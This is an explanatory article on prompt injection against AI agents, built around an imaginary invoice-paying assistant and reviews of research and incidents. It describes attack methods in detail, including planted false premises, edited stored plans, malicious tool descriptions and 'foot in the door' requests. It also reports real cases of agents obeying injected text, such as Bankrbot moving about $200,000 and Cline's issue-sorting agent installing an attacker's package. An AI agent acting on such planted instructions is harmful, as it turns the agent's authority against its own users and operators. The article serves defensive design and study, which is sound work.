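# Prompt injection against AI agents' plans, and safety constraints that depend on the model's own interpretation

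## How an agent reads, plans and acts, and where its rules are kept

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its developer or user. When the target is a chatbot that can only reply to its user, the harm is mostly limited to what the user then believes. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as sending email, changing files or moving money, so an attack on it can do more damage.

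Agents read emails, web pages and search results in the same stream of text as their instructions, so an outsider who adds text to that stream may be able to change what an agent does next. Many safety rules are in the stream too, written as sentences that the model has to read and apply. An injection can therefore change how the model applies those rules as well as what task it carries out.

### An accounts assistant

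Take an imaginary agent that handles the bills of a small design firm. It reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. The firm is its operator, the party that sets it up, and the office manager is its user. The agent has five tools: it can search the inbox, look up a company in the firm's supplier list, make a payment, send an email, and put a question to the manager. The firm has written three rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any request:

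1. Pay only suppliers on the company's list.
2. Ask before any payment above 1,000 euros.
3. Never send client data outside the company.

To use a tool, the model produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. For a payment, the arguments are the recipient, the account number and the amount.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the system prompt, a description of each tool and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and passes them to the model. The model returns tokens that form either a reply for the user or a tool call. The model does not run tools itself, so when it requests one, the software runs it, appends the output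 to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and GitHub, the code-hosting company, describe the same cycle in documentation for their own agents.

Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an email the agent read at step two is still in the prompt at step nine. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version only when the history grows too long.

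*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, condenses the loop into two lines:

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ are the actions so far, and $O_{1:t-1}$ are the observations (what the tools returned). The model $\pi$ samples its next action $A_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on all of $H_t$. $H_t$ contains both the manager's request and a stranger's email, so both affect what the agent does next.

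Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the invoices that came in this week. A normal run goes as follows.

| Step | What the model requests | What the software adds to the context | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for this week's invoices | Three emails: Brandt Paper, 420 euros; Oriel Print, 1,850 euros, with a request for the client's contact list; Kestrel Couriers, 95 euros | None yet |
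| 2 | Look up all three companies | Brandt and Oriel are on the list, with their account numbers; Kestrel is not | Rule 1: Kestrel gets no payment |
| 3 | Pay Brandt 420 euros, to the account on the list | Confirmation | Rule 2: below the limit, so no question |
| 4 | Ask the manager about Oriel's 1,850 euros | The manager's approval | Rule 2 |
| 5 | Pay Oriel 1,850 euros, to the account on the list | Confirmation | Rules 1 and 2, both satisfied |
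| 6 | Email Oriel that the money is on its way, without the contact list | Confirmation | Rule 3 |

The assistant then tells the manager that it has paid two invoices, put Kestrel's on hold and declined Oriel's request for the contacts. All three rules worked because the model read them, matched them to the situation and acted on them. Nothing else in this design would have stopped a payment to Kestrel, so if the model had requested one, the payment tool would have sent the 95 euros.

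### One sequence of tokens

Bolin explains that in the interface Codex uses, every item in the prompt is labeled with a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. These labels do not work like permissions in an operating system.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that a chat template joins all the messages into one continuous sequence. The template differs from model to model and uses special marker tokens to show where each message starts and what role it has. Only these markers distinguish an instruction from data. The model processes the body of an email through the same attention mechanism (the computation by which it relates tokens to one another) as the operator's rules.

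Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and a badly written program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's input, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no counterpart to this. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and at that level there is no distinction between instructions and data. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

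*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) adds a measurement to that argument from how the models work. The researchers trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to a stretch of text. They found that style outweighed the role markers, so text that sounded like a user's registered as a user's even when it sat between tool markers. Developers do train models to respect the markers, and most of the models in one of the agent tests ignored a plainly worded planted command nearly every time. But this is a learned tendency, and no mechanism in the model enforces it.

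### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The usual form at that time was *direct* prompt injection, in which the user types messages that try to persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker does not need access to a model that retrieves text from elsewhere. They coined the term *indirect prompt injection* for instructions that an outsider plants in content and the model follows as if they came from its user or operator. Their demonstrations included an attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which at the time could run in a browser sidebar and read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them. They also listed email as a delivery route, since an attacker can send a message to an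 inbox that an assistant reads. They argued that when a model has access to other software, processing retrieved text comes close to running a stranger's code.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that a third party carries out an indirect attack and that the victim is often the model's own user. In the case of the accounts assistant, the manager has no reason to attack it, but anyone who knows the firm's email address can write to the inbox.

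All such text is *untrusted content*, which means any text the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. An email from Brandt Paper is untrusted even though Brandt is an honest, longtime supplier, because an attacker may have broken into Brandt's mailbox. The supplier list is trusted as long as only the firm's staff can edit it.

Security engineers have long called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program with more authority than they have into using that authority on their behalf. Here, the assistant can move money out of the firm's account, which Kestrel Couriers cannot do itself. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and recommends that designers assume the models will sometimes be confused and limit the resulting damage.

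### Choosing one step at a time, or writing the plan first

An agent's *plan* is the sequence of steps it intends to take, whether written down or implicit in its next choice. The run in the table had no written plan. The model reasoned about what to do, took a step, observed the result and repeated the cycle, a pattern known as ReAct. Most agents work this way, and it suits tasks where the inbox's contents aren't known in advance. In this run, it also meant that the model made every decision after step 1 with three outsiders' emails in its context.

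A plan-first agent fixes its whole sequence of steps before it runs any tool. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built one in which the model writes a complete plan from the user's request, and an ordinary program then executes it but cannot add, drop or reorder steps. A plan-first accounts assistant might plan to find the week's invoices, look up each sender, pay the listed ones up to 1,000 euros, and ask about the rest. An instruction in Kestrel's email could not add a step, because the plan would already be fixed when the assistant opened the email.

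An agent is plan-first only if the model cannot revise its planned sequence of steps once it has read untrusted content. Writing the plan down is not enough. In Codex, the model records its plan with a built-in tool, but it can use the same tool to update the plan after reading a file or a web page.

Even when an agent's sequence of steps is fixed, an attacker can change the data those steps use. Girrens and Wang separate *control flow*, which steps the agent takes and in what order, from *data flow*, which values pass from one step to another. In their example, an attacker has put a different bank account in an invoice. The agent looks up the invoice and pays it, as the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. The agent took the right steps in the right order, and the invoice did not need to contain an instruction. This is why the accounts assistant takes account numbers from the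 supplier list and ignores the ones in the emails.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

A *constraint* is a rule about what the agent may do, whatever its task. The accounts assistant has three constraints. A developer can put a constraint in either of two places.

An agent's rules can be kept in the prompt or in an external checker. A rule in the prompt is a *model-interpreted constraint*, which takes effect only if a language model reads it and applies it correctly. An *external checker* is ordinary program code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. What a developer writes in the prompt, or in a project's file of standing instructions, shapes what the model tries to do, while the Claude Code program enforces permission rules regardless of what the model has read. The program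 first checks deny rules, which block an action, then ask rules, which require a question to the user, and then allow rules. The accounts assistant's first rule would work naturally as a deny rule and its second as an ask rule. All three of its rules are currently sentences in the system prompt, so they are all model-interpreted.

Readers can't tell from a prompt's wording whether code enforces a rule or whether the rule depends on the model to interpret and follow it. Codex gives its model a message that describes which folders it may write to and when it should ask permission. Part of that message is enforced by a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks forbidden file and network access. But according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the tool that runs shell commands, and tools from other providers have to supply their own safeguards. A developer who read only the message could easily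 overestimate how much of it is enforced by code.

Security engineers call a checker of this sort a *reference monitor*. CSF Tools' *AC-25* page, from NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires it to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A language model makes a poor reference monitor by this standard, because the text it is supposed to guard against goes into the same context as its rules, and the model is too large for anyone to test completely.

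*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and check every action at the point where it would reach a file, a network or an account. The paper says that a model that resists manipulation leaves less for those checks to catch, but that security must not depend on the model alone. It concedes that a checker enforces only the policy someone has written, and that establishing whether the policy captures what the user meant is an open problem. Such a policy is harder to write for Rule 3, which requires someone to define "client data" in terms that a program can recognise, than for Rule 2, which compares two numbers.

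When a safeguard goes wrong, it *fails open* if the action goes ahead and *fails closed* if the action stops. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, gives an example from networking. A network switch normally sends traffic only to the machine it is meant for, but if someone floods the switch's address table until it overflows, some switches send all traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's. MITRE's definition concerns errors, but with agents the same question arises when someone deceives the safeguard.

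Claude Code fails closed in at least one respect. When it cannot fully parse a shell command, it asks the user for approval instead of assuming the command is harmless. Girrens and Wang's system abandons the request if any of its checks fails. A payment tool that refused any invoice whose amount it could not read would also fail closed, though some payments would be late. By contrast, when the accounts assistant's model misreads rule 1, no later check can stop its tool call, and the payment goes out.

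## Tracing how injected text changes a plan

The accounts assistant will pay Kestrel Couriers if its model requests the payment, so its builder has to know what text could lead the model to make that request. To find out, the builder lists every channel through which outsiders' text reaches the model, then traces each one to the choices the model makes after reading that text.

### Listing the channels

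*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent designs against an attacker with no access to the model or its servers. Such an attacker can still use anything the agent reads: user prompts, retrieved documents and web pages, tool outputs, shared memory, and messages from other agents. The attacker can also use tool descriptions, which the software puts in the prompt before the user has asked for anything, and plans that some agents save and read back later.

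Suppose the firm has given the accounts assistant a notes file that it keeps from week to week, a saved plan for the weekly payment run, and a currency converter from an outside developer. The list then looks like this.

| Channel | Who could write to it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attached invoices | Anyone who knows the firm's address | After the inbox search |
| Tool results | Staff, for the supplier list; the bank, for payment confirmations; the outside developer, for exchange rates | After each call |
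| Tool descriptions | The firm, for its own five tools; the outside developer, for the converter | From the start, and at every later step |
| Notes file | The assistant, after it has read emails; anyone with access to the file | In later runs |
| Saved plan | The same | At the start of each run, and whenever the assistant checks its progress |

Tool results from a reputable company can also contain injected instructions, so a trace needs to include them. Around the start of December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was answering ordinary queries with errors that contained instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), these included requests for the computer's login name, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under. The connection had a valid certificate and the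 developer's checks pointed to Alibaba's own servers, but this only establishes where the text came from. Alibaba described the responses as a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them as prompts. There is no sign that any agent complied.

An agent that takes messages from other agents needs a row for those too. In May 2026 an attacker asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to decode a post in Morse code on the social network X. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, which was a transfer order for Bankrbot, an agent that manages cryptocurrency wallets. Bankrbot followed the order and moved about $200,000 in tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's account. Bankrbot's developers had once blocked orders from Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* (2026) reports that they left the block out of the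 latest version.

### Following a channel to a choice

Kestrel's email arrived in step 1 of the example run. Because earlier observations stay in the context, the email could affect steps 2 to 6 and the closing report to the manager.

For each of those steps, the builder lists what the model still decides: which tool to call, which arguments to give it, whether a rule applies, whether the task is finished, and what to tell the user. The builder leaves out anything that code decides. A builder could wrongly leave out account numbers because, in the example run, they came from the supplier list. But the model copied them into the payment requests, and an email containing a different number could affect what it copies. Account numbers therefore stay on the builder's list until code does the copying.

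The trace also has to include what the model writes. If the assistant puts a summary of Oriel's email in its notes file, next week's run will read Oriel's claims as the assistant's own notes. Puppala and colleagues tested the effect of this persistence by stopping two of their agents from writing to long-term memory. This cut success rates by up to 35 percent for planning manipulation and for retrieval poisoning, which puts misleading passages in otherwise relevant documents. In the standard setup, the average success rate was 0.47 for retrieval poisoning and 0.44 for planning manipulation. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the log showed, for example, an unauthorised tool call, a corrupted goal or memory, or a wrong answer that they could trace to the attack. Nearly all of this work used one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which is now old, so the drop is more informative than the rates.

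### Six kinds of change

Planted text can change a plan in at least six ways, and the accounts assistant is open to all of them.

The simplest change is an added step. Text in Kestrel's email leads the assistant to forward the week's invoices to an outside address before paying Brandt and Oriel as usual. The manager gets everything they asked for, so they have no reason to look at the log. Planted text can also replace the goal, perhaps by being written as a corrected version of the manager's request. The assistant might then spend the whole run collecting client contacts and pay nobody, which the manager would probably notice sooner.

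Reordering is harder to spot. Rules 1 and 2 both require a step before a payment, either a lookup in the supplier list or a question to the manager. If an email about a deadline leads the model to pay Oriel first and ask afterwards, the log contains the same steps as a normal run, but the manager's answer comes after the payment.

Injected text can change a plan by stating a false premise, without giving any instruction. Suppose Oriel's email says that the manager approved all of this quarter's invoices by phone. The model may understand rule 2 correctly but conclude that the manager has already agreed, and skip the question. A filter that searches emails for commands would miss this email because it contains none.

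Injected text that alters a value, such as the bank account in Girrens and Wang's invoice example, changes only the data flow, while text that adds or reorders steps changes the control flow. A false premise can change either.

In the last kind, someone with access to the saved plan edits it, inserting a payment to Kestrel between the payments to Brandt and Oriel. At the next run, the assistant reads the plan as its own earlier work. The manager's request and that week's emails may contain no injected text, so a builder who inspected only those would not find the cause of the payment.

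### Edited plans, and how well they fit the task

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, studied edited plans in agents that browse the web for a user. They write the agent's context at time $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the user's prompts, $d_t$ is data from outside such as web pages, $k$ is fixed knowledge including the system prompt, and $h_t$ is the stored history. As in the formula for the agent loop, what the agent does next depends on the whole context. An attacker adds a limited amount of text, $\delta$, to some part of the context:

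$$c_t^* = c_t \oplus \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \beta$$

Adding $\delta$ to $p_t$ is direct prompt injection, adding it to $d_t$ is indirect prompt injection, and adding it to $h_t$ is what the researchers call memory injection. Some agents also keep a plan $P_i$ for the current session $i$. *Plan injection* is an edit to that plan:

$$c^* = (p_i, d_{i,t}, k, h_{i,t}, P_i \oplus \delta_P)$$

The experiments make little use of the formulas, but the formulas specify which part of the context an attacker must be able to write to.

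The researchers attacked two open-source agents, both running on GPT-4o. Browser-use has a single controller that picks the next step from the user's goal and the history so far. Agent-E has a planner that breaks the request into subtasks and a navigator (on the smaller GPT-4o-mini) that carries them out in the browser. After each subtask, the planner checks progress and may revise the plan, so Agent-E is not plan-first in the sense of the previous section.

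They then varied how well the inserted steps fitted the user's request. An *unrelated* step contains only the attacker's goal, such as sending the user's address to a website in the middle of a recipe search. A *task-aligned* step connects that goal to the subject of the request. A *context-chained* insertion adds intermediate steps that make the harmful one look like a natural continuation. For example, the inserted steps could be to find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is closest, and then send the address to the attacker's site.

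On Agent-E, how well the injected steps fit the user's task made a large difference. When the aim was to send out private data, unrelated steps never worked, while task-aligned steps worked in 35.6 percent of attempts and context-chained steps in 53.3 percent. The type of question also mattered. Task-aligned steps made Agent-E express the attacker's opinion in 94.7 percent of attempts on opinion questions, but give a false answer in only 18.7 percent on factual ones. Even unrelated steps worked in 70.7 percent of attempts on opinion questions. Search results can contradict a false fact, but the planner has nothing to check an inserted step against when the question asks for an opinion. Each category had only 15 examples, and the researchers ran each one several times, so small differences between categories mean little.

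In these experiments the attacker writes directly to the agent's stored plan or history, which is more access than a web page gives. The researchers call this attacker restricted because it cannot change the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt. But the planner receives text in the plan as its own earlier work, whereas an attacker who controls only a web page has to persuade the agent to put the text there. Realistic routes to this access include unprotected storage on the user's device, a cloud service that holds the agent's history, and a malicious browser extension. An earlier prompt injection can also plant the text if the agent saves it.

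The difference in access affects how to read the paper's comparison of context-chained edits with ordinary prompt injection. On a second set of 45 web tasks, both kinds of attack extracted private data more than 80 percent of the time when the agents had no defences. The researchers then put tags around web content, with an instruction to treat it as data, and added safety guidelines to the system prompt. With these defences, ordinary injection mostly failed, but context-chained edits still succeeded in 46 percent of cases on Agent-E and 63 percent on Browser-use. The tags covered only web content, and the edits were in the stored plan. The result is good evidence that a stored plan needs its own protection, but weaker evidence that such edits are more persuasive than a well-written web page.

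### One injection before the plan exists

In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) studied an attacker whose access is closer to an outsider's. The attacker can add one piece of text to what a planner reads before it writes its plan, disguised as a tool result or a retrieved document. The planner turns the user's goal into a list of steps, an executor carries them out with simulated tools, and a critic reviews the plan and the outputs and returns a verdict of "aligned", "drifted" or "unsafe". The same model plays all three roles. One attack replaces the goal, another demands that a particular step come first, a third supplies false facts, and a fourth gives the planner a different role with its own restrictions. Wang tested the attacks on nine models and four tasks (a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan), for a total of 3,479 episodes.

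GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 0.68, and Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had rates near zero, even though their plans changed under attack. Wang attributes this to a blind spot that the planner and critic share when they run on the same model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, appeared immune.

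These conclusions depend on an odd definition of success:

$$\text{ASR} = P\big[v \in \{\text{drifted}, \text{unsafe}\}\big]$$

Here $v$ is the critic's verdict, so an attack counts as successful if the critic flags the result and as "stealthy" if it flags nothing. GPT-5's high score could mean that it is easily misled as a planner or that it is quick to flag problems as a critic. It does flag output often, including 52 percent of unattacked travel plans and 17 percent of unattacked financial reports. In the trials without a critic, the success rate has no clear meaning. Wang gives it as 1.00 for all nine models in one passage and as 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 in another.

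The evidence for a shared blind spot is mixed. Wang asked two supposedly independent models to score how well plans that the critics had passed agreed with the user's goal. Unattacked plans averaged 1.00, while GPT-4o's attacked plans averaged 0.80 and Llama-3.3-70B's averaged 0.68. One of the judges was Llama-3.3-70B, itself one of the attacked models, but its scores agreed closely with those of the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1. If anything, this counts against Wang's explanation, since Llama could detect the problem in its own plans when asked to score them.

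Another of Wang's tests supports the same conclusion. When asked to critique its own plans, Llama-3.3-70B caught between 30 and 100 percent of attacks, depending on the type, although the paper's main text gives the figure as zero. GPT-4o caught at most 10 percent, so the blind spot may be real for that model. Even then, it isn't obvious that the cause is the planner and critic reacting to the planted text in the same way. The critic in Wang's formal model receives only the goal, the plan and the outputs, so the planted text can reach it only through them.

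Wang's second defence has a model from another family write its own plan for the same goal, and raises an alarm when the two plans differ by more than a set amount. It raised an alarm in every attacked DeepSeek-R1 episode, even though, by Wang's measure, the attacks had not changed DeepSeek-R1's plans at all. Those alarms must come from ordinary differences in how the two models plan. The published detection rates cover only attacked episodes, so they don't show how often the defence would interrupt normal work.

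One of Wang's findings still holds because it does not depend on any critic. Wang also measured how far each plan differed from an unattacked plan for the same task, as the share of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one plan into the other. Unattacked plans also differ from each other, since models sample their output. The table averages Wang's figures over the four tasks and, for attacked plans, over the four attacks.

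| Model | Difference between plans, no attack | Difference under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Grok-3 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A single piece of planted text changed the plans of eight of the nine models well beyond their normal variation. GPT-5 had the second-smallest increase of the eight, so these results do not support the claim that more capable planners are more vulnerable. The zeros for DeepSeek-R1 look suspicious because its plans did not vary even without an attack, and a fault in how the test software recorded them would give the same figures. The measure counts both harmful and harmless changes, and Wang did not test whether harmless extra text would also change the plans.

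### A harmless request first

Wang's planner writes its whole plan at once, whereas an agent that chooses one step at a time has a new chance to reject planted text at every step. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) found that the step-by-step agents they tested seldom did so.

ReAct agents write a short passage of reasoning, called a thought, before they act. The researchers added a harmless, irrelevant request, such as a small calculation, before the harmful request in planted text. They named the attack "foot in the door", after a psychology experiment in which people who had agreed to a small request became more likely to agree to a larger one. They measured the success rate as the share of runs with usable output in which the agent called the harmful tool with the parameters the attacker wanted. Across 510 test attacks and four models, the average success rate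 rose from 41.9 to 76.4 percent when the harmless request was added. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 9.3 to 65.5 percent when that request was a calculation.

To find out why this worked, the researchers wrote sentences directly into the agents' thoughts. When a thought included both requests, the agents carried out the harmful one 97.1 percent of the time. When it included only the harmless one, they still did so 93.0 percent of the time. Some agents expressed doubts in a thought but went ahead. The researchers conclude that these agents judge safety mainly while forming a thought, and rarely reconsider an action once a thought contains it.

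The most useful log line for tracing the accounts assistant is therefore the first thought after an email arrives. If it mentions anything that the sender wanted and the manager did not, the later steps may already be compromised. The percentages are dated because the four models (GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral and two versions of Llama 3) are far behind current ones. A language model also made up the tools' responses.

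### Plans that change through a tool's description

The developer of the currency converter in the table of channels can influence the assistant before it opens any email. *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026, examines what a malicious tool can do through its description, the text the model reads to learn when to use the tool. The attacker first has to get the tool into the agent's collection. That is a real obstacle, but developers often install tools in bundles, and many tools come from outside contributors and get little or no review.

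The malicious tool's description then presents it as a helper for a legitimate tool. In one example, a financial news tool needs a company's stock symbol, and the malicious tool is described as converting names into symbols. Agents called it even when the model already knew the symbol. The malicious tool can then collect whatever the agent passes to it, or return false information. One of the researchers' tools was described as checking the format of stock prices, but it raised the prices it handled by 10 percent. In another test, a tool changed Netflix's symbol to Nike's.

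Li and colleagues automated the attack and ran it against 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two software kits for building agents. For each tool, their program generated a malicious companion tool and gave an agent five tasks. The agent called the companion before or after the target tool in 50 of the 66 cases, and the companion collected data in 48 and corrupted data in 45. These totals count any tool for which the attack succeeded at least once in five attempts, so they can make the attack look more reliable than it was. Getting the companion called usually worked more often than that minimum. In both kits, at least half of the tools that were hijacked by a companion running before them were hijacked in all five attempts.

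The developer of the accounts assistant's converter could describe the tool as a required check on account numbers before any payment. The assistant would then call it before paying Brandt, send it the correct number and get back a different one. The attack would add a step to the plan and change a value, even though every email that week was harmless. Reading the description at installation may not help, because some tools load their descriptions from the developer's server each time the agent starts.

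### From an issue title to thousands of computers

Cline makes a coding agent that developers install on their own machines. From 21 December 2025, Cline used a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Code, to sort the problem reports ("issues") that users file in its public GitHub repository. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how anyone with a GitHub account could use the second agent to take over Cline's software releases.

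The attacker's text entered through the title of an issue. Willison (2026) explains that the sorting workflow put each new title into the prompt of an agent that could run shell commands. The title in Willison's example combines a false premise with an added step. It looks like a tool's error message and implies that the agent must install something before it can continue.

The agent installed a package that the attacker controlled, and the rest of the attack didn't need a language model. According to the security company Snyk, a script in the package tampered with stored files that the repository's automated jobs shared. One of those jobs published Cline's nightly test versions, and the attacker could use it to steal the publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's regular releases.

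The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), which draws on GitHub's records, dates a GitHub issue containing planted instructions to 28 January 2026. Khan had tried unsuccessfully to warn Cline by email, and published the flaw on 9 February. Cline's maintainers fixed it about half an hour later and deleted the workflow. On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), reports that the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. That version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

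The link between the January issue and the stolen token is less well documented than either event. Khan had tried the attack only on a copy of the repository, and one of the reports that the AI Incident Database collects still calls the tampering "suspected". The flaw itself is not in doubt, and a trace of the sorting agent would have exposed it. Anyone could write an issue title, and the model read that title at the start of each run and could then run any command.

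## Finding which constraints depend on the model's own reading

A trace of the accounts assistant gives its builder a list of the choices that outsiders' text can affect, such as which supplier to pay and what to write in an email. The firm has rules about most of those choices. To learn which rules would still hold if the model chose badly, the builder answers four questions about each one:

1. Where is the rule?
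2. What evaluates it?
3. What text reaches the evaluator?
4. What happens when the evaluator is wrong, absent or unsure?

### Answering the four questions

Many rules sit outside the system prompt. The manager may have typed one into the chat, the assistant may have saved one in its notes file, and coding agents load more from instruction files in a project's folders. A rule's location determines who can change it and how long it stays in the model's context. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, replaces most requests for the user's permission with a *judge model*, a second language model that decides whether a proposed action may run. The judge model takes its own settings from the user and the organisation's administrators but ignores any in the project's settings files. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a project could otherwise supply its own permissions.

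The agent's own model, a judge model, an external checker or a person can evaluate a constraint, and it isn't always clear which from a feature's name. For example, Claude Code's "hooks" run automatically at set points, such as before each tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can be a script or a prompt to a Claude model, and a model still interprets any rule in a prompt hook.

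The agent's own model reads the whole context, but other evaluators may read much less of it. For example, the judge model in auto mode reads the user's messages and the commands the agent runs, but not their output. Both models read the project's main instruction file, so one badly worded instruction there can mislead both.

An evaluator can be absent because it broke or because someone turned it off. If a hook relies on a checking server that is not connected, the hook fails open, meaning Claude Code records an error and carries on. Anthropic advises developers to use permission rules for anything that must never happen. People also turn safeguards off for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

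Suppose the design firm adds two vaguer rules to its original three: be discreet about clients, and query any invoice that looks unusual. The inventory then looks like this.

| Rule | Where it is | What evaluates it | Text that reaches the evaluator | Result if the evaluator is wrong | What might leave it unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay only listed suppliers | System prompt; the list is in a file that staff edit | The assistant's model | Whole context, including the supplier's email | Money goes to an unlisted company | A name that nearly matches one on the list |
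| 2. Ask before any payment above 1,000 euros | System prompt | The assistant's model | Whole context, including any claim that the manager has approved | A large payment goes out without a question | An invoice in dollars |
| 3. Never send client data outside the company | System prompt | The assistant's model | Whole context, including the request for the data | A supplier receives the data | A client's address on a delivery note |
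| 4. Be discreet about clients | System prompt | The assistant's model | Whole context | An email to a printer mentions a client's money troubles | Almost any mention of a client |
| 5. Query unusual invoices | System prompt | The assistant's model | Whole context, including the invoice | The assistant pays a forged invoice, or asks about every genuine one | A new supplier with no earlier invoices |

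All five rules depend on the same model reading the same context, so a single misleading email could affect several of them. If the model doesn't apply a rule, the tool call runs. Nothing in the design determines whether the model asks the manager or goes ahead when it is unsure.

### Precise rules that nobody enforces

The table treats all five rules alike, but a program could easily apply rule 2 and could not apply rule 4. In *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, sorts rules on two scales. One runs from fuzzy to concrete and describes how clearly the rule is defined. The other runs from soft to hard and describes the mechanism that enforces it. A hard mechanism is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, while a soft one relies on a machine-learning model and may fail on any given occasion.

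Baracaldo's examples from content moderation show how the scales relate. A program can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, but "prevent hateful speech" has no exact definition, so the best available enforcement is a trained classifier. Baracaldo considers both methods sound. The paper also describes an intermediate method, in which software splits a complicated instruction into small parts, checks the model's work on each, and has it redo any part that fails.

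Baracaldo warns against relying on soft enforcement for a concrete rule when a hard mechanism is available. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the developer is only asking the model to comply, and also uses the name more loosely for any rule that a developer tries to enforce by prompting. The approach appeals to developers because it works the same way for every rule. They can write "never delete the database" as quickly as "be polite", and the model will usually appear to follow both. Baracaldo does not object to putting rules in a prompt as guidance, since they may help the model choose a suitable plan, but considers it a mistake to count that guidance as enforcement.

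Rules 1 and 2 of the accounts assistant are Pretty Please rules. Rules 4 and 5 are fuzzy, and the firm can expect at most soft enforcement of them as written. Rule 3 is partly fuzzy because of the term "client data", but a program can still block attachments from the client folder on emails that leave the company. The builder can therefore enforce that part in code and leave the rest to the model. The builder could split Rule 5 in a similar way if the firm decided that "unusual" included any invoice at least twice the size of the supplier's previous one.

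Baracaldo's third dimension is where in the application enforcement happens, such as in the model itself or at the point where a tool call leaves it. This affects how a builder counts safeguards, because Baracaldo counts the model, its training and its prompt as one layer of protection, even if further training makes the model follow its rules more often. By that count, all five of the accounts assistant's rules rely on the same single layer.

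### How reliable a rule is while the model can read it

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, measured how often a current agent breaks rules of this kind when no document contains an injection. They built test environments with databases and working tools, and wrote ten types of rules, including limits on amounts, hours when transfers are forbidden and a requirement for a second approval. In every violation, the agent was allowed to use the tool but used it in a forbidden way, for example by transferring more than the limit.

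The attacker in this study controls the user's request. For the accounts assistant, the attacker would be a manager, or someone using the manager's account, who asks it to pay Oriel's 1,850 euros without the required question. The attacker cannot alter the rules, the tool descriptions or the state of the database that the evaluator receives. The study therefore tests how well a model applies a rule when the user wants it broken, but does not directly test the effect of planted text in a tool result.

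The test contains 1,070 in-domain episodes, from environments similar to those used for training data, and 304 out-of-domain episodes, from less similar ones. Half of each set are threat episodes, in which a request leads to a violation, and half are legitimate. The attack success rate is the share of threat episodes in which at least one violating call runs before anything blocks it.

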